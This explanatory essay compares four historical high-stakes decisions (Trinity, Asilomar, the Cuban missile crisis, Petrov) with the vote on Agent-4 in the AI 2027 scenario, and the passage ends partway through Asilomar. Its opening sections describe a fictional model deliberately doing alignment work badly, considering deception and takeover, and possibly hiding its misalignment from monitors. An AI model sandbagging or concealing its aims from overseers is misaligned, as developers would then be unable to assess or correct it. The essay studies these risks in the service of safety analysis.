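# What Trinity, Asilomar, the Cuban Missile Crisis and Petrov Suggest About High-Stakes AI Decisions

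## The four cases and the AI decisions they are compared with

In some scenarios where artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe, the outcome depends on one decision by a handful of people. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a month-by-month story of how one American company might build AI systems more capable than any human. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their write-up of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that millions of people have read the story, including US Vice President JD Vance.

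People who think about high-stakes AI decisions often look to four historical cases for guidance: the first atomic test in 1945, the pause in genetic engineering in 1974 and 1975, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a false missile warning in the Soviet Union in 1983. In each case, a few people had to choose on poor evidence, and at least one option could have led to catastrophe.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

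By September 2027 in the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4 working on its AI research, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity. Agent-3, an older model that monitors Agent-4, then finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some tasks in alignment research, which is the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. Noise would normally make performance worse. One explanation is that Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing this work badly, and the noise interfered with that effort.

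Other evidence comes from probes that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. They repeatedly suggest that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about deception and AI takeover when their work gives them no reason to. The web edition, *AI 2027* (from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's nonprofit research group), adds that OpenBrain's safety researchers have studied "model organisms", small experimental stand-ins for a scheming AI, and found that their methods could not reliably detect scheming or train it away.

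This evidence does not settle whether Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims other than those its developers intended. The probes and adversarial tests are both prone to false alarms. The model organisms show that a schemer could hide, but not that Agent-4 is one. Sceptics inside the company add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 watches it in a secure data centre.

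In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, and the worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They had earlier proposed to management bringing back Agent-3 and having it design a successor that people could understand and trust, even if it was less capable. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind. A slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring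 while work continues at almost full speed.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Staff apply quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem, and in 2030 a later AI system kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain first locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies until they contradict one another. It then has the evidence to shut the model down. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, because the replacement speeds up research only about 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

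Two of the ten members vote differently between those votes, though they have the same evidence both times. The slowdown ending attributes the result to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the leak, the pressure and the fear all come before the branch and so belong to both endings. The story doesn't explain why the two members vote differently. This is partly because the team finished the race ending first, as the course that seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises.

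The AI Futures Project says it aimed for predictive accuracy, and neither ending is a recommendation. Its team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-plays of a crisis). They reject many of the choices in both branches, although they think slowing down is the better choice at this decision point. The date was also a rough forecast. The team then considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later.

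The AI Futures Project made its recommendation in *AI 2040*, a second scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at everything) until 2040. Axios' *First look* reported on it on 9 July 2026. The group also wrote *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on the original story in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors one month behind it, so it would lose its lead if it paused for a few weeks.

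### Frontier models and misaligned models

Agent-4 is an imaginary frontier model, and OpenBrain is an imaginary frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what a model can do and sets no threshold for size or computing power, because the frontier moves as the technology and its uses change. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, does set a threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including those used in later modifications, and that a frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations according to *AI 2027*, a fifth of the Californian threshold.

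Misalignment is harder to pin down. Under a common definition, quoted in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a system is aligned when its goals, values and behaviour match what its creators or operators intended. But scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, present systems have, so in practice most research deals with behaviour rather than goals.

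In the story, a model ends up with the wrong aims even though nobody wanted it to. The developer writes down the principles it wants the model to follow, then trains it mostly by rewarding success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training is meant to instil honesty, but outside a narrow range of claims that can be checked, the training process can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest, so it rewards both. The model develops whatever habits scored best. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants profit and complies with regulations only as far as he must. Such a model need not malfunction in any ordinary sense, and may do excellent work.

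In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that a very capable model which understands its situation might also realise that it is misaligned and conceal this until it no longer needs to. Developers usually improve a product by watching it fail and fixing the fault, but this fault might not appear until it was too late to fix. This is a disputed conjecture about future systems. If it is right, it explains why the committee has such poor evidence for judging Agent-4's goals. All of the evidence is indirect, consisting of odd test results and signals from probes that nobody fully trusts.

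Lawmakers have begun to treat loss of control as a category of risk. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, sets out the catastrophic risks listed in SB 53. Besides help with weapons of mass destruction, they include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

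### What makes a branch point

A branch point is a moment in a scenario when one identifiable choice sends events down sharply different paths. The vote on Agent-4 is a clear example and has the usual features. A few people choose between discrete options, to continue or to stop, with ambiguous evidence, extremely high stakes and little time. Often, as in this case, a rival will also gain from any delay.

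These features affect one another. With a year to spare, the committee could order more tests until the evidence was good enough, but it doesn't have a year because of DeepCent. If DeepCent did not exist, the committee would lose little by waiting, and the worried researchers would probably win the argument without having proved anything. The options are also less distinct than a vote makes them look. In the race ending, OpenBrain does more or less what the chief executive proposed as a compromise, so a member who voted for extra safeguards would in effect have voted to race.

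Kokotajlo and colleagues could write down both paths from the branch point in their story, but a historian has only the path that was taken. Calling a past decision a branch point therefore means making a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Some of these claims are well supported, but others rest on little more than how dramatic the moment was.

### The four historical cases

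| Case | Who decided | Time available | Evidence | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity test, July 1945 | Leaders of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme | About three years from the first worry to the test | Calculations; no experiment could settle the matter short of the test itself | Go ahead, or stop | The test went ahead and the atmosphere did not ignite |
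| Asilomar, 1974–75 | A committee of scientists under the biochemist Paul Berg, then a conference of about 140 people | About seven months between the call for a pause and the conference | Conjectured hazards, no known case of harm | Carry on, halt, or resume under safeguards | A voluntary pause in some experiments, then a return to most of the work under graded safeguards |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | President Kennedy, with his advisers in the ExComm; Nikita Khrushchev on the Soviet side | Thirteen days, the first six in secret | Aerial photographs of missile sites; doubt about warheads and Soviet aims | Diplomacy alone, blockade, air strike, invasion | A naval blockade, then a deal under which the Soviet missiles left Cuba |
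| Soviet missile warning, September 1983 | Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer | Minutes | Satellite warnings of up to five launches, without confirmation from ground radar | Report an attack, or report a false alarm | He reported a false alarm, correctly |

Trinity, in the New Mexico desert, was the first atomic bomb explosion. Physicists on the project had asked whether its heat could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the nitrogen in the air and burn off the atmosphere.

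Asilomar is the Californian conference centre where biologists met to discuss recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a bacterium with new genes might escape from a laboratory and spread disease, and some had already agreed to halt certain experiments temporarily.

The Cuban missile crisis began when American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm), to work out a response.

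Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported missiles on their way from the United States. He had to tell his superiors whether to believe the warning.

The cases fit the pattern unevenly. The biologists at Asilomar had months and faced no enemy, only competition between laboratories. The physicists at Trinity had a question that calculation could at least address, and Petrov decided alone. The Cuban Missile Crisis looks most like the scene in *AI 2027*, since both have a closed room, divided advisers and a rival. But the ExComm only advised Kennedy, who could overrule it, and nobody in the story can overrule the Oversight Committee in the same way.

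### What a comparison with history can do

An analogy between one of these cases and an AI decision cannot show how the AI decision will turn out. Four cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and people remember them because they were dramatic. None of them ended in catastrophe, so they include no example of the failure that matters most.

The cases can suggest mechanisms. In October 1962 many of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike, but secrecy gave them several days to change their minds, and by the end of the first week a majority backed a blockade. This raises the question of whether any given AI committee will have similar time to reconsider. History can also give base expectations, which are rough ideas of what is normal before anyone looks at the details. For instance, a new warning system will probably produce false alarms, and the satellite system Petrov was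 watching had not been in service long.

The same example shows how easily an analogy can mislead. Petrov was right to disbelieve the alarm, but the members who disbelieve the alarm about Agent-4 are wrong, and in the race ending almost everybody dies as a result. Someone who learned from 1983 to distrust the sensors would vote with the majority in that ending, while someone who learned to avoid irreversible steps would vote to pause. The executives would answer that a lost lead over China is irreversible too. We can't choose between these lessons from the events of 1983 alone; we need an argument about AI.

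In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo assesses his own comparison with nuclear arms control point by point. He says it holds because a leading power restrained itself to get a deal, but fails because a country's warheads are very unlikely to turn on their owner.

There are six competing views of what settled the four historical cases. The first, which draws mainly on Trinity, is that careful analysis can answer the frightening question before anyone has to act. Admirers of Asilomar believe in self-restraint, with scientists noticing a danger early and halting their own work. Many accounts of the missile crisis credit group deliberation, in which a few advisers argued their way to a better option than the one they started with. Others credit an individual like Petrov, who happens to be on duty and declines to pass on the alarm. The political scientist Graham Allison and those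 who follow him argue instead that organisational routines and internal bargaining determine many decisions, leaving the people at the top less choice than they seem to have. The last view is that luck produced much of what later retellings attribute to the wisdom of the deciders.

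## Trinity and the view that analysis can settle the question first

Trinity is the best example for people who trust analysis to settle the question first. Some of the best theorists of the time studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it couldn't. The army tested the bomb three years after the question first came up.

### From Berkeley to the test site

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb might work. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller was already more interested in fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, and hoped that the heat of a fission bomb could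 start it in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This led him to worry that a bomb able to ignite deuterium might also ignite the nitrogen in the air.

Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview, transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. By his account, Teller pointed out that two nitrogen nuclei could collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned.

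At Los Alamos, Teller then gave the problem to Konopinski, whose calculations Bethe considered much better than his own. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an internal report in 1943, though only references to it have been found. LA-602, the version people now cite, is by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller and dates from August 1946. By then five atomic bombs had exploded, so nobody at Trinity could have read it before the test. They relied on the earlier work, which was probably similar.

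Hours before the test, Enrico Fermi, an associate director of the laboratory, offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and if so whether it would destroy the world or only New Mexico. General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, was annoyed, but Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, reports that Groves later thought the joke had calmed people down. Bethe told Horgan that the danger never crossed his mind at the test, and that he was worrying about the initiator, a component he had helped to design. James Conant, a senior science administrator, was watching from the base camp. The flash lasted longer than he expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

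### What LA-602 calculated

A fire spreads when each burning patch heats the next one enough to ignite it. Nuclear burning could spread through air in the same way only if fusion in each newly heated region produced energy faster than the region lost it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared those two rates across a range of temperatures.

They first considered how much energy fusion in the air could release. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel one another, so they fuse only when heat drives them together very fast. Nitrogen was the main concern because the other common nuclei in air are more stable and would yield little energy. They considered hydrogen separately, since a bomb might raise clouds of steam over the ocean, and judged it no more dangerous than nitrogen.

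To calculate how fast nitrogen would burn, they needed its cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it, so they used the full geometric size, about two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), and assumed that every collision within that area caused a reaction, even at low energies where repulsion would keep most nuclei apart. This was a generous assumption, because the measured cross sections for nitrogen reacting with neutrons and with alpha particles (helium nuclei) peaked at only about an eighth of a barn.

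They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the figure for a reaction that emits an alpha particle, and that all of this energy stayed in place and heated the air. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous value.

Then they worked out the loss. At such temperatures air is a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons. The nuclei pass energy to the electrons, and the electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so nearly all of it escapes and does nothing to keep the reaction going. The safety factor is the ratio of the two rates:

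safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy produced

When the factor is above 1, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out. On the two-barn assumption, the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air grew hotter. It reached about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, an energy that corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees, several thousand times the temperature at the centre of the sun. The authors called the shrinking margin disquieting.

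They argued separately that no bomb could get the air that hot. The particles that fusion releases travel a long way before giving up their energy, so a small hot spot would lose them to the cold air outside. To retain enough of the energy, a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius, which contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus carries 15 MeV on average, so the nuclei alone need 6 × 10³² MeV. Complete fission of one kilogram of uranium or plutonium yields about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. The bomb would therefore need to fission over a million kilograms completely, whereas the Trinity core was about 6 kilograms, according to Carr.

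A still larger bomb would heat enough air for another effect to matter. Escaping radiation would collide with fast electrons and take energy from them, so the air would lose energy faster. According to the abstract of LA-602, this effect, a form of Compton scattering, makes a chain reaction in air impossible.

The paper's last page is more cautious than its abstract. It concludes that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but allows for a remote chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself. It also notes that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. The final sentence calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

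That further work supported them. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what it would take to ignite a planet. They found that the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium as they have, along with a bomb of 20 million megatons.

LA-602 is persuasive because it sets a bound instead of making a forecast. To rule out ignition, the physicists only had to show that nitrogen could not burn fast enough even if it were far more reactive than anyone believed. The same physicists were poor at forecasting the yield of their bomb, which required knowing how a complicated machine would behave. In Carr's account, Norman Ramsey, a future Nobel laureate, bet on zero. Carr also describes a trial two days before Trinity that seemed to show the implosion would be too weak, until Bethe went through the data again. The first measurement of the yield, about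 18 kilotons, was more than many of the physicists had expected.

### Three in a million

The best-known number in the story, roughly three in a million, comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton for *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the key passages. Compton told Buck it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Buck then wrote that he would not have gone on with the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the earth above that number, and that the result was slightly lower.

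In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the figure in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article warning that a nuclear explosion might still set off such a reaction. Bethe wrote an irritated reply. He insisted that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was simply impossible and "not a matter of probabilities", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

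Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, gives a better reason to doubt the number. He couldn't see how any meaningful calculation would have produced it. LA-602 doesn't estimate the risk or contain any result from which a reader could derive an estimate. A safety factor is a ratio of energies, and a ratio of 1.6 or 100 can't be converted into odds. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

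Kent still thinks that Compton probably said it. If Buck had got it wrong, Compton could easily have corrected her, and he had good reason to, because the article portrays him as gambling with everyone's life. He lived until 1962, and Kent knows of no attempt by him to correct it. Bethe's explanation also changed over the years, from a misunderstanding by Buck to an invention by Compton. In the interview with Horgan, Bethe added that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's, which, if true, means that Compton set the threshold without ever reading the analysis that was supposed to meet it.

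The number has changed in the retelling. In a note to the transcript, Horgan gives Compton's odds as slightly less than "one in three million", about a ninth of the figure Buck printed.

If Compton did mean three in a million, the expected toll was about 7,000 deaths, which is that probability multiplied by the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive. This figure leaves out everyone who would never be born. It also counts the loss of all humanity as no worse than the same number of deaths spread over many separate disasters. By that figure alone, the risk could seem justified if the bomb shortened the Second World War by a single day, because the war killed something like 60 million people in six years, or more than 25,000 a day.

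Kent mainly asks how small such a risk would have to be before anyone should accept it. He was writing about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which a few people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the earth. Physicists had tried to reassure the public with upper bounds on the risk. One was 2 in 100 million, which allows for an expected 120 deaths in a population of six billion. Kent compared such figures with official policy on radiation hazards. He calculated that, to be consistent with that policy, the risk of a global catastrophe should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. Compton's figure, for a single project, is three billion times larger.

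Kent's complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss than his threshold, which a government at war with Germany would have disputed. At Brookhaven, physicists and administrators decided for themselves what counted as safe, after they had the numbers. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable risks beforehand, with people who had no stake in the experiment taking part. If Compton really had a threshold in 1942, he had it before the answer came in, but the public didn't learn of it until seventeen years later. Several AI companies now publish their own risk thresholds.

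### Whether the test depended on the answer

Buck's article is the main evidence that the answer on atmospheric ignition could have stopped anything, and in it Compton makes the project, not the test, conditional on that answer. Later writers move the condition to the testing stage in 1945. Horgan says Compton approved the test based on the odds, and Kent says he was deciding whether to go ahead with bomb tests. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, opens with scientists who bet that the atmosphere would not ignite and "threw the switch". This later version is hard to reconcile with Bethe's account, in which the leading theorists had stopped worrying within weeks in 1942.

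By July 1945 other pressures determined the test date. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Groves wanted him to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated. Groves ordered the test for the 16th, and Carr writes that it would not be postponed "come what may".

The plan was to fire at 4:00 a.m., when few people would be awake to see the flash, but then it rained. Firing in a storm would have brought heavy radioactive fallout down on the surrounding area, while waiting for another day would have left Truman without an answer. Groves and Oppenheimer chose a short delay, which made witnesses more likely. At about 4:45 the meteorologist forecast "possible but not ideal" conditions for 5:30, and the bomb went off at 5:29.

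So the deadline did affect a safety decision, but the decision was about fallout. Fallout was a real hazard, and the planning for it was rougher than the work on ignition. About three weeks earlier, Oppenheimer had written that no community would receive a serious dose even on the most extreme assumptions. Even so, 144 soldiers stood by to evacuate people, and in the last days before the test the project's doctors were still revising the radiation level at which they would send the soldiers in. Carr judges the safety plan "somewhat lacking" in hindsight.

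Ignition seems to have been an open question for the project for a short time in 1942, at least in Compton's mind, and the test does not seem to have depended on it. This helps the case for analysis, because the physicists answered the question early and nobody had to vote on it with the bomb already on its tower. But they had three years only because the bomb took that long to build. If Teller had raised his question in the second week of July 1945, they would have had to answer it under Groves's deadline.

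Nobody knows whether a frightening answer would have stopped the work. Compton's remark about the Nazis suggests that he, at least, would have wanted to stop. But preparations for the test continued after Germany surrendered, ten weeks before Trinity, even though the surrender had removed the danger he weighed against the bomb. The German programme doesn't settle the question either. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that the idea did not please Hitler. But according to Inside Science, Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, largely for logistical reasons.

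### When the analysis itself is wrong

Bethe was right, but people who have only his conclusion can't be as certain as he was, because careful arguments sometimes contain mistakes. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this point into a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The probability of a catastrophe is the sum of two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(argument is sound) + P(catastrophe if the argument is flawed) × P(argument is flawed)

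Suppose a safety analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, and one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious error. Most of the real risk will then usually come from the chance that the analysis is wrong, so the one-in-a-billion figure is a poor guide to how large the risk is.

For Trinity, the first part is zero if Bethe was right that ignition is impossible. All the remaining risk is then in the second part, and a number like Compton's makes some sense. Someone who saw a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of ignition if there was one, would put the overall risk at three in a million. There is no sign that Compton reasoned this way. Even if he had, his figure would have been a judgement about how far to trust the theorists, which could not be calculated from nuclear physics.

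Nuclear weapons scientists made a serious error nine years after Trinity. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to feed the fusion and treated lithium-7, the larger share, as inert. But the bomb's very fast neutrons broke lithium-7 apart, which supplied extra fuel. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

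Bravo's designers came from the same laboratory and worked on the same kind of physics, and they were wrong by a factor of 2.5, while the thinnest margin in LA-602 was 1.6. Sceptics can cite this against LA-602, but the comparison is not quite fair. Bravo's designers were making a best estimate and left out a reaction that mattered. Konopinski and his colleagues assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction, so a surprise in how nitrogen behaved would probably have fallen within their assumption. The 1.6 also applied only at a temperature that no bomb could reach. Their main risk was a process they had not thought of, as they conceded on the last page.

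Teller seems to have seen it much the same way. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July their conclusions had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make it sound safe by comparison, but he was still admitting that there had been some doubt in July.

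### Builders as assessors

Everyone who checked the danger was also building the bomb. Teller raised the question and assigned it to Konopinski, who had also been at the Berkeley meeting. Teller then co-authored the answer. Secrecy made this almost unavoidable, since a physicist outside the project could not know the question existed.

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, finds the same difficulty in lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A judge would need an expert witness, but the physicists who understand the machine mostly want careers in the field that depends on it. In his later article, he argues that agencies are likely to misjudge the risks of their own experiments. He notes that American regulators often act when someone else's product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, but the Energy Department started the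 Brookhaven collider after one risk model had put the chance of creating a dangerous particle at no more than one in 10,000.

Outsiders don't always do better. Dudley was an outsider to weapons work, and he was wrong about the physics. In early 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied matter under high pressure and admitted he knew little nuclear physics, worried that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea, which it did not. But he also told Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider, and he feared a public backlash against science if the reasoning came out. He had a point, and Kent made a similar one about Brookhaven without claiming to have found an error in the physics. The builders were the best judges of whether nitrogen would burn, and in 1942 only they were in a position to decide, but their expertise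 gave them no special authority over how much risk to take with everyone else's lives.

### The "Compton constant"

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposed that AI companies follow Compton's example. The *Guardian* reported that, before they build a superintelligent system, he wants them to calculate the probability that they will lose control of it. He calls this probability the "Compton constant" and put his own estimate at about 90 per cent. He thought it was not enough for a company to feel good about its safety work, and he hoped that a figure on which several companies agreed would give governments the will to set common rules.

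Compton is an awkward model for this because his number was probably never calculated. Bethe and Konopinski are better models, but they had a theory to work with. They knew how strongly nuclei repel one another and how fast hot electrons radiate, and where they lacked a measurement, they used geometry to set a reasonable upper limit. They could also define safety exactly, as a ratio above 1 at every temperature.

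AI researchers have no equivalent of that ratio. They can't yet say what goals current systems have, let alone predict which goals a given course of training will produce. A company that published a Compton constant of 2 per cent would be reporting how confident its staff felt. In Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, nearly all of the risk would fall in the part that covers flawed arguments. The physicists also didn't have to worry that nitrogen would behave differently when tested, as a misaligned model that understood its situation might.

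Tegmark could answer that a bad estimate is still better than none. If one company published an estimate of 2 per cent and another 40 per cent, each would have to explain its assumptions, and outsiders could dispute those assumptions. That is a good reason to ask for the estimates, but not to treat them as calculations like the one in LA-602.

AI developers may find it easier to borrow LA-602's method than to match its certainty. A developer can assume the worst about a model's aims and ask whether the model could cause a catastrophe if it tried. A weak model may well be unable to, in which case its aims hardly matter, just as the true cross section of nitrogen hardly mattered at Trinity. The argument fails once a model is capable enough to do serious harm. The developer then has to know the model's actual aims, which the committee in *AI 2027* could not determine for Agent-4.

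## Asilomar and the view that scientists can halt their own work

In the early 1970s, some biologists stopped certain experiments that moved genes between species until they knew more about the danger. They could not calculate an upper limit on it, as the physicists at Los Alamos could for the danger of igniting the air. People who believe scientists can halt their own work treat this pause as the model case, because it came before anyone had been hurt and ended in agreed rules.

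Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the organisers, argues in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that Asilomar succeeded because the researchers themselves were the first to point out the danger. In his view, the public trusted them because they spoke up despite having strong reasons to keep quiet. Katja Grace interviewed David Baltimore, a fellow organiser, for a study commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Baltimore told her that companies followed every recommendation even though they had no duty to do so (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*).

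### From one experiment to a moratorium

Berg wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry foreign genes into animal cells. According to Yi (2025), his graduate student Janet Mertz began work on the virus in December 1970. She proposed putting SV40 DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory in New York State. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), recounts the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) and reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other colleagues, and in autumn 1971 he postponed the step that would have put the virus's genes into bacteria.

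The first warning came from Pollack, who worked outside Berg's laboratory and could raise the danger because biologists discuss their experiments before doing them. Secrecy kept outsiders from calling Los Alamos with a similar warning. Pollack told an interviewer that he would probably have rationalised the danger away if his own work had been at stake. Grace found that Berg and others had noticed the same habit among biologists, who readily agreed that experiments might be dangerous, except for their own.

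The problem grew in 1972 because Mertz and a colleague discovered that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which join easily to any other DNA cut the same way. Work that had required rare skills soon became simple. In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics. The next morning, the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and a smaller majority voted to publish the letter. In it, the conference's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned of new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a study committee.

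The Academy asked Berg to lead it. By then his own restraint had had little effect on anyone else. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some scientists requesting plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on) planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up two years earlier. Berg recalled being "really shocked". In April 1974 he and six colleagues met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and decided to ask everyone to stop together.

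Their letter appeared in *Science* in July with eleven signatures, including those of Boyer and Cohen, who had the most to lose. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1: making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
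- Type 2: joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other viral DNA that can copy itself.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plans to join animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It also asked the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. It acknowledged that its concern was based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait.

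### Whether biologists observed the halt

Berg writes that the moratorium was "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same phrase, and Grace reaches the same conclusion, partly from what the organisers said. But nobody enforced the moratorium, and none of these accounts mentions an inspection. The evidence for compliance is mostly the organisers' testimony and the absence of known violations.

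Other evidence also suggests that scientists observed the moratorium. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop his Type 1 experiments. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter but soon turned against the restrictions, and later complained about how long he had waited to start his experiments. The field was also small, and biologists got credit for a discovery only by publishing it, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to hide the result for months or admit to breaking it. Someone may have done so, but the halt probably held, at least among the leading laboratories.

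The halt was also modest. The signatories asked for a pause on a short list of experiments, much less than the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that the National Library of Medicine describes. Grace reports that they kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. The planned meeting also gave the people who stopped a date when they could expect to argue for starting again. The moratorium therefore shows that a small profession can give up a few experiments for seven months, but it is much weaker evidence that scientists would give up a whole field indefinitely.

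### How the meeting reached agreement

Berg chose whom to invite to Asilomar. About 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries attended, and nearly all the scientists were molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists could attend if they filed no stories until the meeting ended. On Monday 24 February, Baltimore told the participants that if they could not reach a consensus, they had nobody else to turn to.

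By Tuesday the participants were quarrelling. A working group on plasmids proposed a long and strict classification of experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause one, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. Watson called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer of the NIH, one of the organisers, demanded to know what had changed in six months.

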